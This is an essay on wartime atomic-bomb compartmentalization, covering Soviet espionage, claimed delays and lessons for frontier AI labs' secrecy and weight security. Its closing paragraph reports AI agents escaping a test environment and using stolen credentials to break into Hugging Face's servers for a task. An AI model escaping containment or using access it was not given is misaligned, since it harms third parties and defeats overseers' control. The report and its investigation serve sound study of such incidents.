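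Much less is known about Seborer. He had studied electrical engineering and came to Los Alamos from Oak Ridge in December 1944. His group developed the circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at the same instant. In the spring of 1945 he was on loan to a team preparing to measure the July test, and both groups wanted him. After the war he moved to the division that assembled and stockpiled the weapons.

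The FBI heard about Seborer's spying from Jack Childs, an informant inside the American Communist Party. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a former lawyer for the Soviet trading agency in New York, told Childs that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb." But Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found a 1947 KGB message that described Seborer's group as having "hardly been used for work." They suggest he may have reported to the GRU before the KGB took over. Nobody outside Russia knows what he gave the Soviets. He left the United States in 1951 and lived in Moscow until his death in 2015.

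*The New York Times* reported in 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other Los Alamos spies. Carr disagrees, arguing that Seborer was almost certainly not on the scientific staff and would have received only the information his tasks required. That is a good reason to think he knew little about metallurgy or the physics of the weapon. But Carr infers what Seborer saw from what the rules allowed, and Greenglass, who had the same rank and was under the same rules, learned much more than they allowed. Ralph Carlisle Smith, who had run the laboratory's wartime patent office, confirmed in 1956 that people could leave safes open as long as someone with access was watching. He also thought that anyone in the assembly division who knew a little nuclear physics could have worked out the principle of implosion.

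### Leaks from the other sites

May joined the British project in 1942 and moved to Montreal in January 1943 to work on reactors. Officers at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa already knew that he was a Communist and an atomic scientist when they approached him. Shortly before the end of the war, he gave one of them samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, a fissile isotope made from thorium, and wrote a report on what he knew. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the embassy, defected in September 1945 with papers that led to May's arrest. May confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year sentence.

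May learned about the Canadian work through his own duties. He learned most of what he knew about American reactors on three visits to the Met Lab in Chicago. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, he came to understand some of the problems that engineers had overcome at Hanford through these visits. The committee thought he probably also took the uranium samples from Chicago. May said that most of the information he passed on was about to be published. The committee did not believe him because he had seen much that was still secret in 1951, but having seen it does not prove that he passed it on.

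Koval worked on radiation safety at Oak Ridge and then in Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bombs. Haynes told the Nuclear Museum that Koval was an active source throughout, but it is unclear what he sent because the GRU has released so little. His job was useful for spying because a safety technician has to know where the radioactive materials are and has a reason to visit rooms that an operator at a control panel never sees. In 1944, the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from Koval or Seborer.

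Oak Ridge's secrets also leaked from New York. Russell McNutt, a civil engineer and a Communist, took a job with Kellex at Rosenberg's urging and helped design K-25. The KGB wanted him to move to Tennessee, but he had invested in a summer resort in upstate New York and preferred to stay. In Chicago, Clarence Hiskey was a GRU source until the Army sent him to Canada.

John Cairncross, one of the Soviets' first sources, was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who chaired the committee overseeing British atomic research. Cairncross handled all the reports that came to Hankey's office, so dividing knowledge among the scientists could not prevent a leak there.

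Four of the six spies worked at Los Alamos, which had the most open discussion, and none is known to have worked at Hanford. This does not show that open discussion caused the leaks, because only Fuchs and Hall belonged to the staff who could take part in it, and both would have been valuable sources without it. Los Alamos also had what the Soviets wanted most. In 1943 Boris Podolsky, a well-known theoretical physicist, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington with a memorandum on gaseous diffusion. The KGB turned him away after several meetings because he was not on the project and did not want to join. It already had theorists in Russia and wanted people who knew how to put the theory into practice.

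Chance also accounts for some of the difference, since nobody in Moscow arranged for the Army to send Greenglass to New Mexico. The surviving evidence is uneven too. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer all appear in the KGB records that historians have seen, while Koval worked for the GRU. If the GRU's files on Oak Ridge ever open, the comparison may change. Secrets about Hanford could also leak without a spy there, because the scientists in Chicago knew how the reactors worked.

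### What stricter rules would have kept back

Greenglass, Seborer and Koval were already working under the strict form of need-to-know, so extending it to the scientists would have changed little for these three. Better enforcement might have kept Greenglass from sketching the whole bomb, but he would still have known about the lens molds because he made them.

May is the clearest case for stricter compartmentalization. If the District had kept him out of Chicago, he would have known less about American reactors and might have had no uranium to give away, but the Canadian reactor project would have lost some useful advice.

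How much compartmentalization limited what Hall could reveal depends on how much he learned outside his own experiments. A young physicist who saw only his group's measurements could have told the Soviets that implosion was under study and how some of the tests worked, but probably not how the parts fitted together.

Stricter rules would have made the least difference to Fuchs, the most damaging spy. He was assigned to work on implosion, and Peierls had explained in 1941 why a theorist could not do such work with only part of the information. The District could have kept Fuchs away from general meetings and the 1946 conference, which would have narrowed his reports. It could also have barred anyone who had worked on enrichment from moving to bomb design. Carr calls Fuchs nearly unique among senior researchers in knowing both subjects in detail. A ban on such transfers would have kept one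 of those subjects from the Soviets, but it would also have deprived Los Alamos of a very good theorist.

The remaining option was to keep the British out, as Conant had wanted in 1942. That would have kept Fuchs out of the American project, though he could still have told the Soviets what he knew from Birmingham. But the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy found that American scientists almost unanimously thought the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues. Agnew credited James Tuck, a member of the British mission, with bringing the explosive lens to Los Alamos. People there had talked about lenses in 1943, so Agnew may have given the British too much credit, but they did help with implosion.

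### What the Army believed

At the end of the war, the District's historians still believed that its agents had contained every espionage case they detected. By then Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass had each described the implosion bomb to the Soviets without being detected.

Los Alamos severely tests that confidence. Despite all the surveillance there, Groves's men "caught not one spy," as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*. The National Counterintelligence Center says that project agents learned of the espionage at the laboratory in the late summer of 1945. That date fits the exposure of May, but he had never worked there. Nobody identified Fuchs until 1949, when the FBI worked out from the Venona cables that a source in the British mission had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos. MI5 had watched Fuchs in Britain for several months in 1947 but found nothing, because he had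 temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets.

The lack of any known German or Japanese spy also encouraged the Army. In early 1944 the Military Policy Committee reported that "no espionage activities by the Axis nations" against the project had come to light, though there had been "suspicious indications." *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) excerpts a *New York Times* article that mentions five German spies whom the authorities caught before they could steal atomic secrets, and eight Nazi agents who tried to sabotage power plants supplying Oak Ridge. If these are the eight saboteurs who landed in June 1942, they were under arrest before the Army bought the Oak Ridge site.

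Surprise was one of the main purposes of the secrecy, and Haynes regards the absence of German penetration as a kind of counterintelligence success. Germany failed mostly because its espionage was weak and the FBI worked against it effectively, rather than because of the project's own rules. Haynes describes German espionage in the United States as extremely inept. The FBI turned one of Germany's radio operators into a double agent almost as soon as he arrived, and then controlled what Berlin heard from the agents who used his transmitter. German spies therefore hardly tested the rules inside the project. The Soviet Union, which had better agents and willing helpers, got through the same clearance checks, guards and surveillance.

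The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy offers a fair excuse for the Army, which had to worry about a careless remark from any employee because it was trying to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan. This left fewer people to study the backgrounds of the few hundred who knew enough to help the Soviet Union.

### How much time the Soviets saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The device was similar to the Nagasaki bomb (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*). Estimates of how much espionage sped up the test vary widely.

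The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage saved the Soviets at least eighteen months. It reasoned that the American program would have been at least that much further along if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. For instance, the Americans had tried three enrichment methods, and Fuchs could tell the Soviets a great deal about the one that proved best. But the committee had no access to Soviet records. It also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist on the Canadian project who fled east in 1950, among the spies without evidence that he had spied before then.

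Some of Fuchs's former colleagues at Los Alamos thought he had saved the Soviets at least a year. William Laurence, who reported this after the arrest, was convinced that Fuchs had saved them three to ten years, but he gave no calculation. If it was ten, the Soviets would not have had a bomb until 1959 without Fuchs's help. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites experts who credit Fuchs with saving them one to two years.

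Haynes gives no number. He argues that the Soviets already understood the theory and gained practical knowledge of what worked, which spared them the Americans' failed approaches and much of the cost. Cost mattered a great deal to a country devastated by the war. Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet weapons scientist, later wrote that his whole country should be grateful to Fuchs for "the vast amount of information" he provided.

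Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure how much the spies saved the Soviets. In replies to readers, he explains that the Soviets did not entirely trust what the spies sent and repeated all the work independently. He adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium, and that the Soviets had to solve most of those problems themselves.

His second point weakens the larger estimates. The Soviets needed plutonium as well as a design, so if their reactors were the slowest part of the program, saving a year on the design would not have brought the test forward by a year. Fuchs's detailed knowledge of production was about uranium-235, which was no help with a plutonium bomb. A saving of one or two years is plausible, since Fuchs and Hall could confirm a design that the Soviets then built. But these estimates rest on expert judgment, and nobody has traced the saving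 step by step through the Soviet program.

### Whether compartmentalization failed

Critics argue that the project accepted years of friction to protect its secrets, yet the bomb's design still reached Moscow. It came from three people who did not know about each other, which made it more convincing. Haynes called the combination of a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist "ideal" for Soviet intelligence, because an officer with a single source can never be sure that the source is accurate or genuine. The laboratory's rules were permissive for two of the three and strict for the other, but all three got information out.

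The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy counted roughly 200,000 people on the wartime projects and concluded that only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping information of vital importance. It credited this partly to compartmentalization and partly to the difficulty of the science. Soviet intelligence therefore had to find someone with the right training, the right post and the willingness to spy. From 1941 to 1943 the KGB tried to approach leading American scientists whose names it had learned through Cairncross, but none cooperated. Greenglass's case also shows the benefit of compartmentalization, since he was willing and well placed but could not answer the questions that mattered.

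The defense is right about most of the workforce, since a disloyal operator at Y-12 who had seen only needles and red lines could reveal little. But the same figures show how weak the remaining protection was. Fuchs, Hall and May were three of those few hundred people, or about one in a hundred, and one spy was enough to give away the theory of implosion. Compartmentalization reduced the number of people the Army had to trust but did not help it choose them. For that, the District relied on British assurances and hurried background checks.

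The Soviets divided up knowledge among their own agents, but one exception led the FBI from Fuchs to Greenglass. In 1945 the KGB was short of couriers and told Gold to visit both men on the same trip. When Fuchs confessed in 1950, his description of his courier led the FBI to Gold. Gold did not remember Greenglass's name, but he gave the FBI the address of the apartment in Albuquerque. Within days the FBI caught Greenglass, who named Julius Rosenberg. Hall had used different couriers, so Gold could tell the FBI nothing about him, and Hall never faced charges.

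## Whether compartmentalization slowed the bomb

Compartmentalization did not keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union, and many of the scientists who worked under it thought it slowed the American project. Szilard estimated the delay at eighteen months. Examples of wasted time alone can't prove such a claim, because a delay in one part of the project delays the bomb only if that part determines the finishing date. If a chemist waits four weeks for permission to see a report while the plant that needs his result waits eight weeks for pumps, his delay doesn't change the date the plant opens.

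A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date. In the bomb project it changed several times, and it did not always run through the places where people complained most about compartmentalization.

### What the first bombs were waiting for

The supply of enriched uranium determined when the Hiroshima bomb could be ready. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reports that physicists understood the gun design fairly well early on, and that the main difficulty was making enough enriched uranium at Y-12. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, which covers Y-12 because Iraq later tried the same process, puts the plant's output at about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month from January to June 1945. At that average rate, the roughly 60 kilograms in the bomb would have taken about ten months to produce.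 Groves had timed the rest of the work on the gun bomb to finish when the last of the uranium arrived, so faster work elsewhere would have made little difference unless Y-12 had also produced more uranium in early 1945.

The plutonium and the design for the plutonium bomb seem to have been ready at nearly the same time, so a delay in either could have postponed the July 1945 test. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos that February, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021), and the test needed about 6 kilograms. The metallurgists were still deciding how to work with the metal. The suggestion to add gallium, which keeps plutonium in a form that people can shape, came only a few months before the test, according to *Foreword* (2021), the introduction to a collection of technical histories.

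| What the bombs needed | When it was ready | What limited it in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun design | Before the uranium | Little |
| Uranium for one gun bomb | About the end of July 1945 | Output of the Oak Ridge plants |
| Plutonium for the test and the Nagasaki bomb | First delivery in February; enough for both by early August | Output of Hanford's reactors |
| Working implosion design | Proved by the test of 16 July | Explosives, metallurgy and calculation |

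Earlier in the project the limits were different. Until late 1941 the government had not decided to attempt a bomb. In 1942 and 1943 engineers were choosing processes and building plants. Gosling recounts that problems at both Y-12 and K-25 reached crisis proportions in the spring and summer of 1944, and that summer Los Alamos had to give up the plutonium gun. A delay at the beginning could have done the most damage, because all later work had to wait for the decision to build.

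### Szilard's eighteen months

On 10 December 1945, Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalization had held up the bomb for eighteen months at the start of the project and so prevented its use against Germany. Leviero reported the testimony for *The New York Times* in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, was impressed enough to tell an Army captain taking notes to get Groves a transcript in case Groves wanted to reply.

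The failure that Szilard described happened in the autumn of 1940, almost two years before Groves took over. An Associated Press story from the same day as Leviero's, kept with it in Szilard's papers, made the testimony sound like a complaint about Groves by blaming Army officers who had asked scientists to work only on parts of the project. Szilard said that American scientists should have realized by that autumn that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. They missed it because "the two two's were in a different compartment," in the version quoted by the National Counterintelligence Center. He credited the conclusion to three refugee scientists in Britain, Otto Frisch, Rudolf Peierls and Francis Simon, who were free to compare what they knew. The British gave it to Washington in mid-1941.

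The date rules out Groves as the cause of the delay, but compartmentalization could still have caused it, because Bush's 1940 rules already required that policy and kept foreign-born scientists such as Szilard off the Uranium Committee.

The period from the autumn of 1940 to the middle of 1941, however, is about nine months, not eighteen. Szilard may have also counted the months Washington took to act on the British conclusion, but that delay had a different cause. His guess that bombs could have been ready by "about the spring of 1944" also assumes that a good argument in 1940, when the United States was not yet at war, would have led the government to make the same effort it made in 1942.

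His "two two's" also imply that one group of Americans knew how little uranium-235 a bomb needed, while another knew how to produce it. Neither group seems to have existed, so removing the barriers could not have combined their knowledge. According to the official account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, it was still unclear in early summer 1940 whether anyone could separate the isotope on a large scale. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, finds that Americans had done little or no research on how neutrons spread through a mass of uranium before the British sent their results in 1941. Gregory Breit, the physicist in charge of work on the fast neutrons a bomb requires, did no known work on the subject before he resigned in May 1942.

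Secrecy may still have caused some of the delay. If more people had been free to discuss the whole problem, someone might have asked, as Frisch and Peierls did, how much uranium-235 a fast reaction needed. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than Szilard's.

### The slow committees

The government's early uranium work was also slow for reasons unrelated to secrecy. On 1 November 1939 the Uranium Committee, under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, recommended buying materials for experiments. Everyone involved knew what the money was for, but the Atomic Archive text first records the transfer of $6,000 in a memorandum of 20 February 1940. The committee did not meet again until late April.

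The British report of 1941 is a more complicated example. Britain's MAUD Committee, set up to study whether a uranium bomb was possible, finished its work on 15 July. It concluded that a bomb might be feasible in as little as two years with about 11 kilograms of uranium-235. According to the encyclopedia article *S 1 Executive Committee*, Briggs had locked the British papers in a safe. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, had to explain their urgency in person to Conant, Fermi and others.

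Under the need-to-know rule, Briggs should have passed the papers to the people deciding whether to pursue a bomb, who plainly needed to know that British physicists thought one would work. Instead, he kept them in a safe. His inaction was the main problem, but secrecy made it more harmful, because the British could not publish and a single careless or cautious official could block the usual channel. Oliphant got around him by traveling to the United States and talking, which security officers would later try to discourage.

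The Army's arrival ended some of this slowness. In a 1965 interview archived by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled that he had expected to draw up construction plans at once but found people working hard without the urgency that came later. At the University of Virginia, people were keeping academic hours and taking vacations. The Chicago laboratory had five proposals for cooling the reactors. After one morning there, he had two, with helium strongly favored, although the project later went back to water. That afternoon the scientists worked out how much material a bomb needed and told him the answer was accurate to within a factor of ten, which Groves compared to asking a caterer to prepare for somewhere between ten guests and a thousand.

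Groves had reason to make his predecessors look slow. But the five cooling schemes and the factor-of-ten uncertainty in the estimate are specific details, and barriers between groups caused neither. The scientists who gave him the estimate were all in the same room, and none of them had a better one.

### The Navy's uranium columns

The Navy provides the best evidence that a barrier kept useful work from people who needed it. In July 1940 Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, became interested in liquid thermal diffusion as a way to enrich uranium. He filled the narrow space between two upright pipes, one inside the other, with a liquid uranium compound. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. Gosling explains that the lighter isotope gathered near the hot wall, and the rising liquid gradually carried it to the top. In the National Museum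 of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls that one had only to fill the pipes, turn on the steam and cooling water "and go away."

The Uranium Committee considered the method in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing. Secrecy was not the reason, since that October Abelson moved his experiments into the Bureau of Standards, which Briggs ran. The committee's doubts were also reasonable. A report by the Naval Research Laboratory (1943), which supported the work from September 1940 and hired Abelson the next June, shows how long the method took to look promising:

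- The first eleven columns, up to 12 feet tall, used salt solutions, and uranium salts proved hopeless because they broke down on the walls.
- The one compound that might work, uranium hexafluoride, was so scarce that only a few grams had ever existed. The researchers had to devise a way to make it by the kilogram.
- Around February 1942 a 36-foot column gave the first positive result, a separation of 2 percent between top and bottom. The next column did worse.
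- On 22 June 1942 a column with a narrower gap reached 9.5 percent, and one with a gap of about a fifth of a millimeter later reached 20 percent.

By December 1942 the Navy had a small pilot plant that ran for two weeks without a breakdown. In January 1943 the laboratory estimated what it would take to make a kilogram of highly enriched uranium a day. It also proposed making large amounts of uranium enriched to 1.6 percent uranium-235 for the Chicago group's reactors. So by the start of 1943 the Navy had results worth sharing with the Army, although the laboratory wanted more research before anyone designed a large plant.

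According to OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Roosevelt had instructed that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy be kept out of its deliberations. The Navy wanted atomic power mainly for submarines, and Groves gave the Navy's research no direct help. In the spring of 1944, he did not know how far that research had progressed.

He did know about thermal diffusion, which was the first enrichment process he looked into, according to his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column*. He rejected it because enriching uranium to bomb grade this way would have taken an enormous amount of steam. The lowest cost estimate was $2 billion, and he would have raised it to at least $3 billion. He was probably right about thermal diffusion as a complete process, but a plant that enriched uranium only slightly could still supply better raw material to Y-12. Nobody with authority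 over both plants had followed the Navy's progress closely enough to suggest this.

Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about Abelson's work in late April 1944. Accounts of how he learned of it give little detail. One likely source is William "Deak" Parsons, the naval officer who ran ordnance work at Los Alamos (a different man from the District's security chief). In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson's Interview (2002)*, Abelson describes meeting both Parsons and Oppenheimer. If the news did come through Parsons, it reached the Army because a naval officer happened to work at Los Alamos.

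Groves then reviewed the process with Oppenheimer and Teller, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*, and quickly ordered a full-sized plant, S-50, at Oak Ridge. The first columns were running that September, though leaks held back production for months. The plant cost less than 1 percent of the project's total spending.

About a year and a half passed between the Navy's report of January 1943 and Groves's decision in the summer of 1944, but the effect on the bomb was much smaller. The Navy's best single column raised the share of uranium-235 by about a fifth, and a calutron fed with such material could collect roughly a fifth more of the isotope. If Y-12 had used this feed from the start, it would have had its 60 kilograms by the time it had actually made 50. At 6 kilograms a month, the last ten took less than two months. S-50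 did supply some feed in 1945, so Y-12 already had part of this benefit. A larger plant with columns in series might have gained more. On this rough calculation, the late start on S-50 delayed the Hiroshima bomb by between a few days and two months.

Uranium output set the date of that bomb, so even a loss of a few weeks would matter. Compartmentalization did not cause all of the loss. Roosevelt's exclusion of the Navy seems to have been as much a decision about who would run the project as a security measure. Groves could also have asked the Navy for news at any time, since the rules restricting others did not apply to him. But because the system sent everything through him, it depended on his remembering to ask again about an idea he had already rejected.

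### The soldiers at the IBM machines

Richard Feynman's story about his computing group is the best-known evidence that secrecy slowed people's work. Los Alamos used IBM business machines to calculate how an implosion would develop. A deck of punched cards held the numbers for one instant. Operators carried the deck from machine to machine, through about a dozen steps, to calculate the numbers for the next instant, then repeated the process.

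Secrecy caused a small delay in setting up the IBM machines, because the company could not know where they were going and so could not send anyone to install them. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, recounts that the machines arrived on 4 April 1944, three days before John Johnston, an IBM repairman whom the Army had drafted and sent to Los Alamos. In those three days, Feynman and two other physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, assembled most of the equipment from the wiring diagrams.

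Most of the operators were young soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment. Feynman remembered that they punched numbers they did not understand and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over, Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for him to tell the men what the numbers were for. Feynman recalled that once they knew, they worked at night without supervision, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months.

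The laboratory's records broadly support Feynman's account. Archer finds that the group completed less than one problem a month at first, and then twelve between April and July 1945. That is three a month, the same final rate Feynman gave. Archer thinks it was probably in March, a month in which the men finished nothing, that Feynman told them what their work was for.

Several other things had changed as well:

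- In November 1944 the group began using new multipliers that IBM had built at its request. They could divide, or multiply three numbers at once, which the old ones could not.
- In January 1945 Feynman replaced Frankel, who by Feynman's account had stopped supervising anybody and was making a machine print tables of arctangents that the laboratory already had.
- The soldiers began putting up to three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors, so that fewer machines stood idle.

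Output jumped about four months after the new multipliers began running and about two months after Frankel left, so neither change fully explains the timing. Feynman's talk fits better. But several problems may have been in progress at once and finished in April, which would also explain why a month with nothing finished was followed by a rush.

Running three problems at once could by itself account for up to a factor of three in a ninefold improvement. Lewis writes that the colored cards helped cut the time for a problem from three months to about three weeks, but the three weeks is probably an average. When the physicist Robert Christy worked out the time per problem in the same way and asked for a result within a month, Feynman told him it was impossible because each problem still took much longer than that.

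The men managed it anyway by putting the other problems aside and working overtime. They also noticed that a mistake on one card affected only its neighbors in the next cycle, then a few more in the one after that. Instead of stopping to repeat the work, they ran a small deck of about ten cards around the error. The small deck moved faster than the main deck of fifty and could catch up with it. Someone could have spotted this pattern without knowing about the bomb, but knowing the purpose gave the men a reason to look for it and to stay all night.

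The people upstairs, who did other calculations and parts of these on desk calculators, are a possible comparison group. Lewis notes that nobody told most of them what the work was for. But many were scientists' wives and may have known more than the rules allowed, and no one seems to have recorded the group's monthly output, so the comparison can't show how much difference the talk made.

Feynman's story is good evidence that ignorance hurt this group's work, though the ninefold figure may exaggerate the effect. It offers little evidence that ignorance delayed the bomb. The Hiroshima weapon did not depend on these calculations. For the plutonium bomb, Christy's urgent problem was to predict the energy of a design the laboratory had already chosen, and the answer came in time for the test. Slow computing in 1944 may have delayed the choice of that design, since the early problems compared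 different arrangements, but neither Archer nor Lewis identifies a decision that had to wait for the calculations.

Interest in implosion also came late for reasons unrelated to compartmentalization. Tolman had proposed it by 1942, according to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), and an early version came up at Oppenheimer's Berkeley conference that summer. The physicists there could discuss everything, and they preferred the gun design because it looked simpler.

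### How much time secrecy cost

Groves thought compartmentalization made the project more efficient by keeping people on their own tasks. The calutron operators at Y-12 are evidence for his view, since they did well with a red line to follow and no knowledge of the theory. The soldiers who ran the IBM machines are evidence against it, because they made their best improvements after learning things he would have thought they had no need to know. The difference probably lies in the work. Engineers had already reduced the operators' job to instructions, while the computing group was still inventing its methods.

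Franck took a middle position. At the Chicago conference in September 1945, he conceded that the Army had needed its strict secrecy but said the policy had exacted a "stiff price" in wasted talent and "the loss of precious time," according to the National Counterintelligence Center. He was a critic of Army policy, which makes his concession more convincing. His complaint about wasted talent is also plausible for Chicago, where many able physicists had little say in the reactors after DuPont took over. By 1945, though, the timing of the first bombs depended on metal from Oak Ridge and Hanford and on the implosion design at Los Alamos, so a physicist in Chicago could lose months without delaying them.

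In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Stanley Goldberg (1995) argues that postwar histories made too much of the scientists' virtuosity, especially at Los Alamos. In Goldberg's view, Groves understood that their work was only one of many critical components. The budget supports Goldberg, since most of the money went to the plants that made bomb material. Most of the people who described the harm compartmentalization did were scientists, and they naturally described the delays they saw. But this argument can go too far, because the plants also depended on scientific advice. Y-12's chemists did not know that water could make their uranium dangerous until Segrè came to sort out their measurements, and an accident there could have stopped the project's most important work.

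The claims about lost time differ a good deal in strength.

| Claimed delay | Was time lost? | Did it delay a bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Late start on thermal diffusion | Shown: about a year and a half | Plausible: a few days to two months, only partly because of secrecy |
| Los Alamos planning without reliable production schedules | Shown, but nobody measured it | Not shown |
| Soldiers computing without knowing the purpose | Very likely, though other changes contributed | Not shown |
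| IBM unable to install its machines | Shown: about three days | Very unlikely |
| Failure to see in 1940 that a uranium-235 bomb was practical | Plausible: up to about nine months | Plausible, but hard to separate from slow committees |
| Eighteen months lost to Army compartmentalization | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Compton thought the project's scientists were exchanging too little data, Tolman thought the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict, and Condon resigned partly over the barriers between sites. Their warnings date from 1942 and 1943, so they aren't evidence of which dates slipped in 1945. The three men may still have been right about losses that left no record. The thermal diffusion case is known only because Oppenheimer eventually heard about Abelson's columns and Groves built the plant. If another laboratory had a useful method that nobody at Los Alamos or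 Oak Ridge heard about, no document would list the weeks it could have saved.

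## What the record suggests for frontier AI labs

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, face some of the choices that Groves faced. They hold knowledge that rivals and foreign governments want, and some of it could do harm if it spread. But they are private businesses in peacetime, and a result from the Manhattan Project applies to them only if they share the conditions that produced it.

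### What the companies restrict

In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was using "information tenting." The company shared information about a project only with employees it had "read into" that project, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only team members with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Dataconomy's (2025) summary of the newspaper's report. Cleared employees could presumably talk freely with each other, so the arrangement resembled Los Alamos more than the control rooms at Y-12.

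Both outlets link the tighter security to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tents cannot prevent distillation, because anyone who can use a product can collect its answers. OpenAI had tented o1 before DeepSeek's model came out, so it must already have had other reasons for secrecy.

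A statement of 5 December 2026 describes a much narrower restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They did not disclose how many employees can see the findings or who grants access. Anthropic's commitment covers these findings, and the statement sets out no general rules for dividing up knowledge inside the company.

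The companies disclosed that the weaknesses existed but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They could hardly have hidden everything, because they wanted other organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards built on different mathematics. The announcement helps attackers a little, since ruling out the new standards points them to the older ones. Groves had the same worry about the censors' list of forbidden subjects. But without the announcement, the owners of vulnerable systems would have had no warning to act on.

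Five months earlier, Anthropic had published detailed attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use. The company seems to have based its decision to publish on how much damage the findings could do, rather than keeping all cryptography research secret.

### Protecting files and protecting ideas

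A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in very large files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model. The files are too large to memorize, so a company can protect them roughly as the Army protected enriched uranium, by keeping them in a few guarded places and watching what leaves. The company can do this without keeping researchers ignorant, since many of them can experiment on a model through a controlled system that doesn't let them download it.

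A research idea, such as a better way to train a model, may fit into a few sentences, and an employee who understands it will still understand it after changing jobs. To keep the idea secret, a company has to either trust the people who learn it or limit who learns it through compartmentalization.

| What needs protecting | Can a person carry it in his head? | Would the owner notice something missing? | What would a thief still need? |
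|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | No | Yes, if the accounts are precise | A bomb design |
| Bomb design | Mostly | No | Plants to make uranium or plutonium |
| Model weights | No | No, because the original stays in place | Computers to run the model |
| Research idea | Yes | No | Computers, data and staff to train a model |

Stolen model weights could save a rival more work than the stolen bomb design saved the Soviet Union, which still had to make its own plutonium. A rival with the weights of a finished model could skip training altogether. The strictest controls therefore belong on the weights, where they also restrict least what researchers can learn from each other.

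### Arguments over tighter compartments

People who want tighter security point to theft by foreign states. The online essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* considers the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that AI may be the greatest weapon people will ever make. If so, it argues, "even doing as well as the Manhattan project is not enough," because the Soviet Union had at least three successful spies at Los Alamos.

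Labs also have a reason to withhold dangerous findings. An attacker can use a method for breaking a cipher as soon as he reads it, while the people who rely on the cipher may need years to replace it. Withholding the method probably only delays attackers, however. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Labs can keep doing the research, as she urges, and still delay publishing the most dangerous results.

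Critics worry that tighter compartments would slow research and hide risks from the safety staff who are supposed to reduce them. A safety researcher outside a compartment may not know that a model exists, let alone which of its behaviors to ask about. Workers on the bomb likewise could not ask for information they needed when they did not know it existed.

Secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny. In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the policy researcher Charlotte Stix describe companies' internal, often private, development of AI as a serious threat to society. A model that only its maker uses has no customers to report strange behavior, so insiders may be the only people who see it. The cryptography findings support their concern, since models had helped find weaknesses that mattered to much of the internet before those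 models were released.

Publishing some test results may not be enough for outsiders to judge a model's risk. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who studied OpenAI's biological risk tests of o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk." o1-preview was an early version of o1, which OpenAI had developed in a "tent," meaning that only approved staff had access to the project. The article argues that companies should share enough results for outside experts to check such claims, and should disclose breakthrough capabilities as soon as they discover them.

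Immediate disclosure need not be reckless, even for an attack on cryptography, because a company can reveal that a model has a capability without explaining how to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic took roughly this approach in December, but they withheld the exact dates, so outsiders could not check how long they had waited.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

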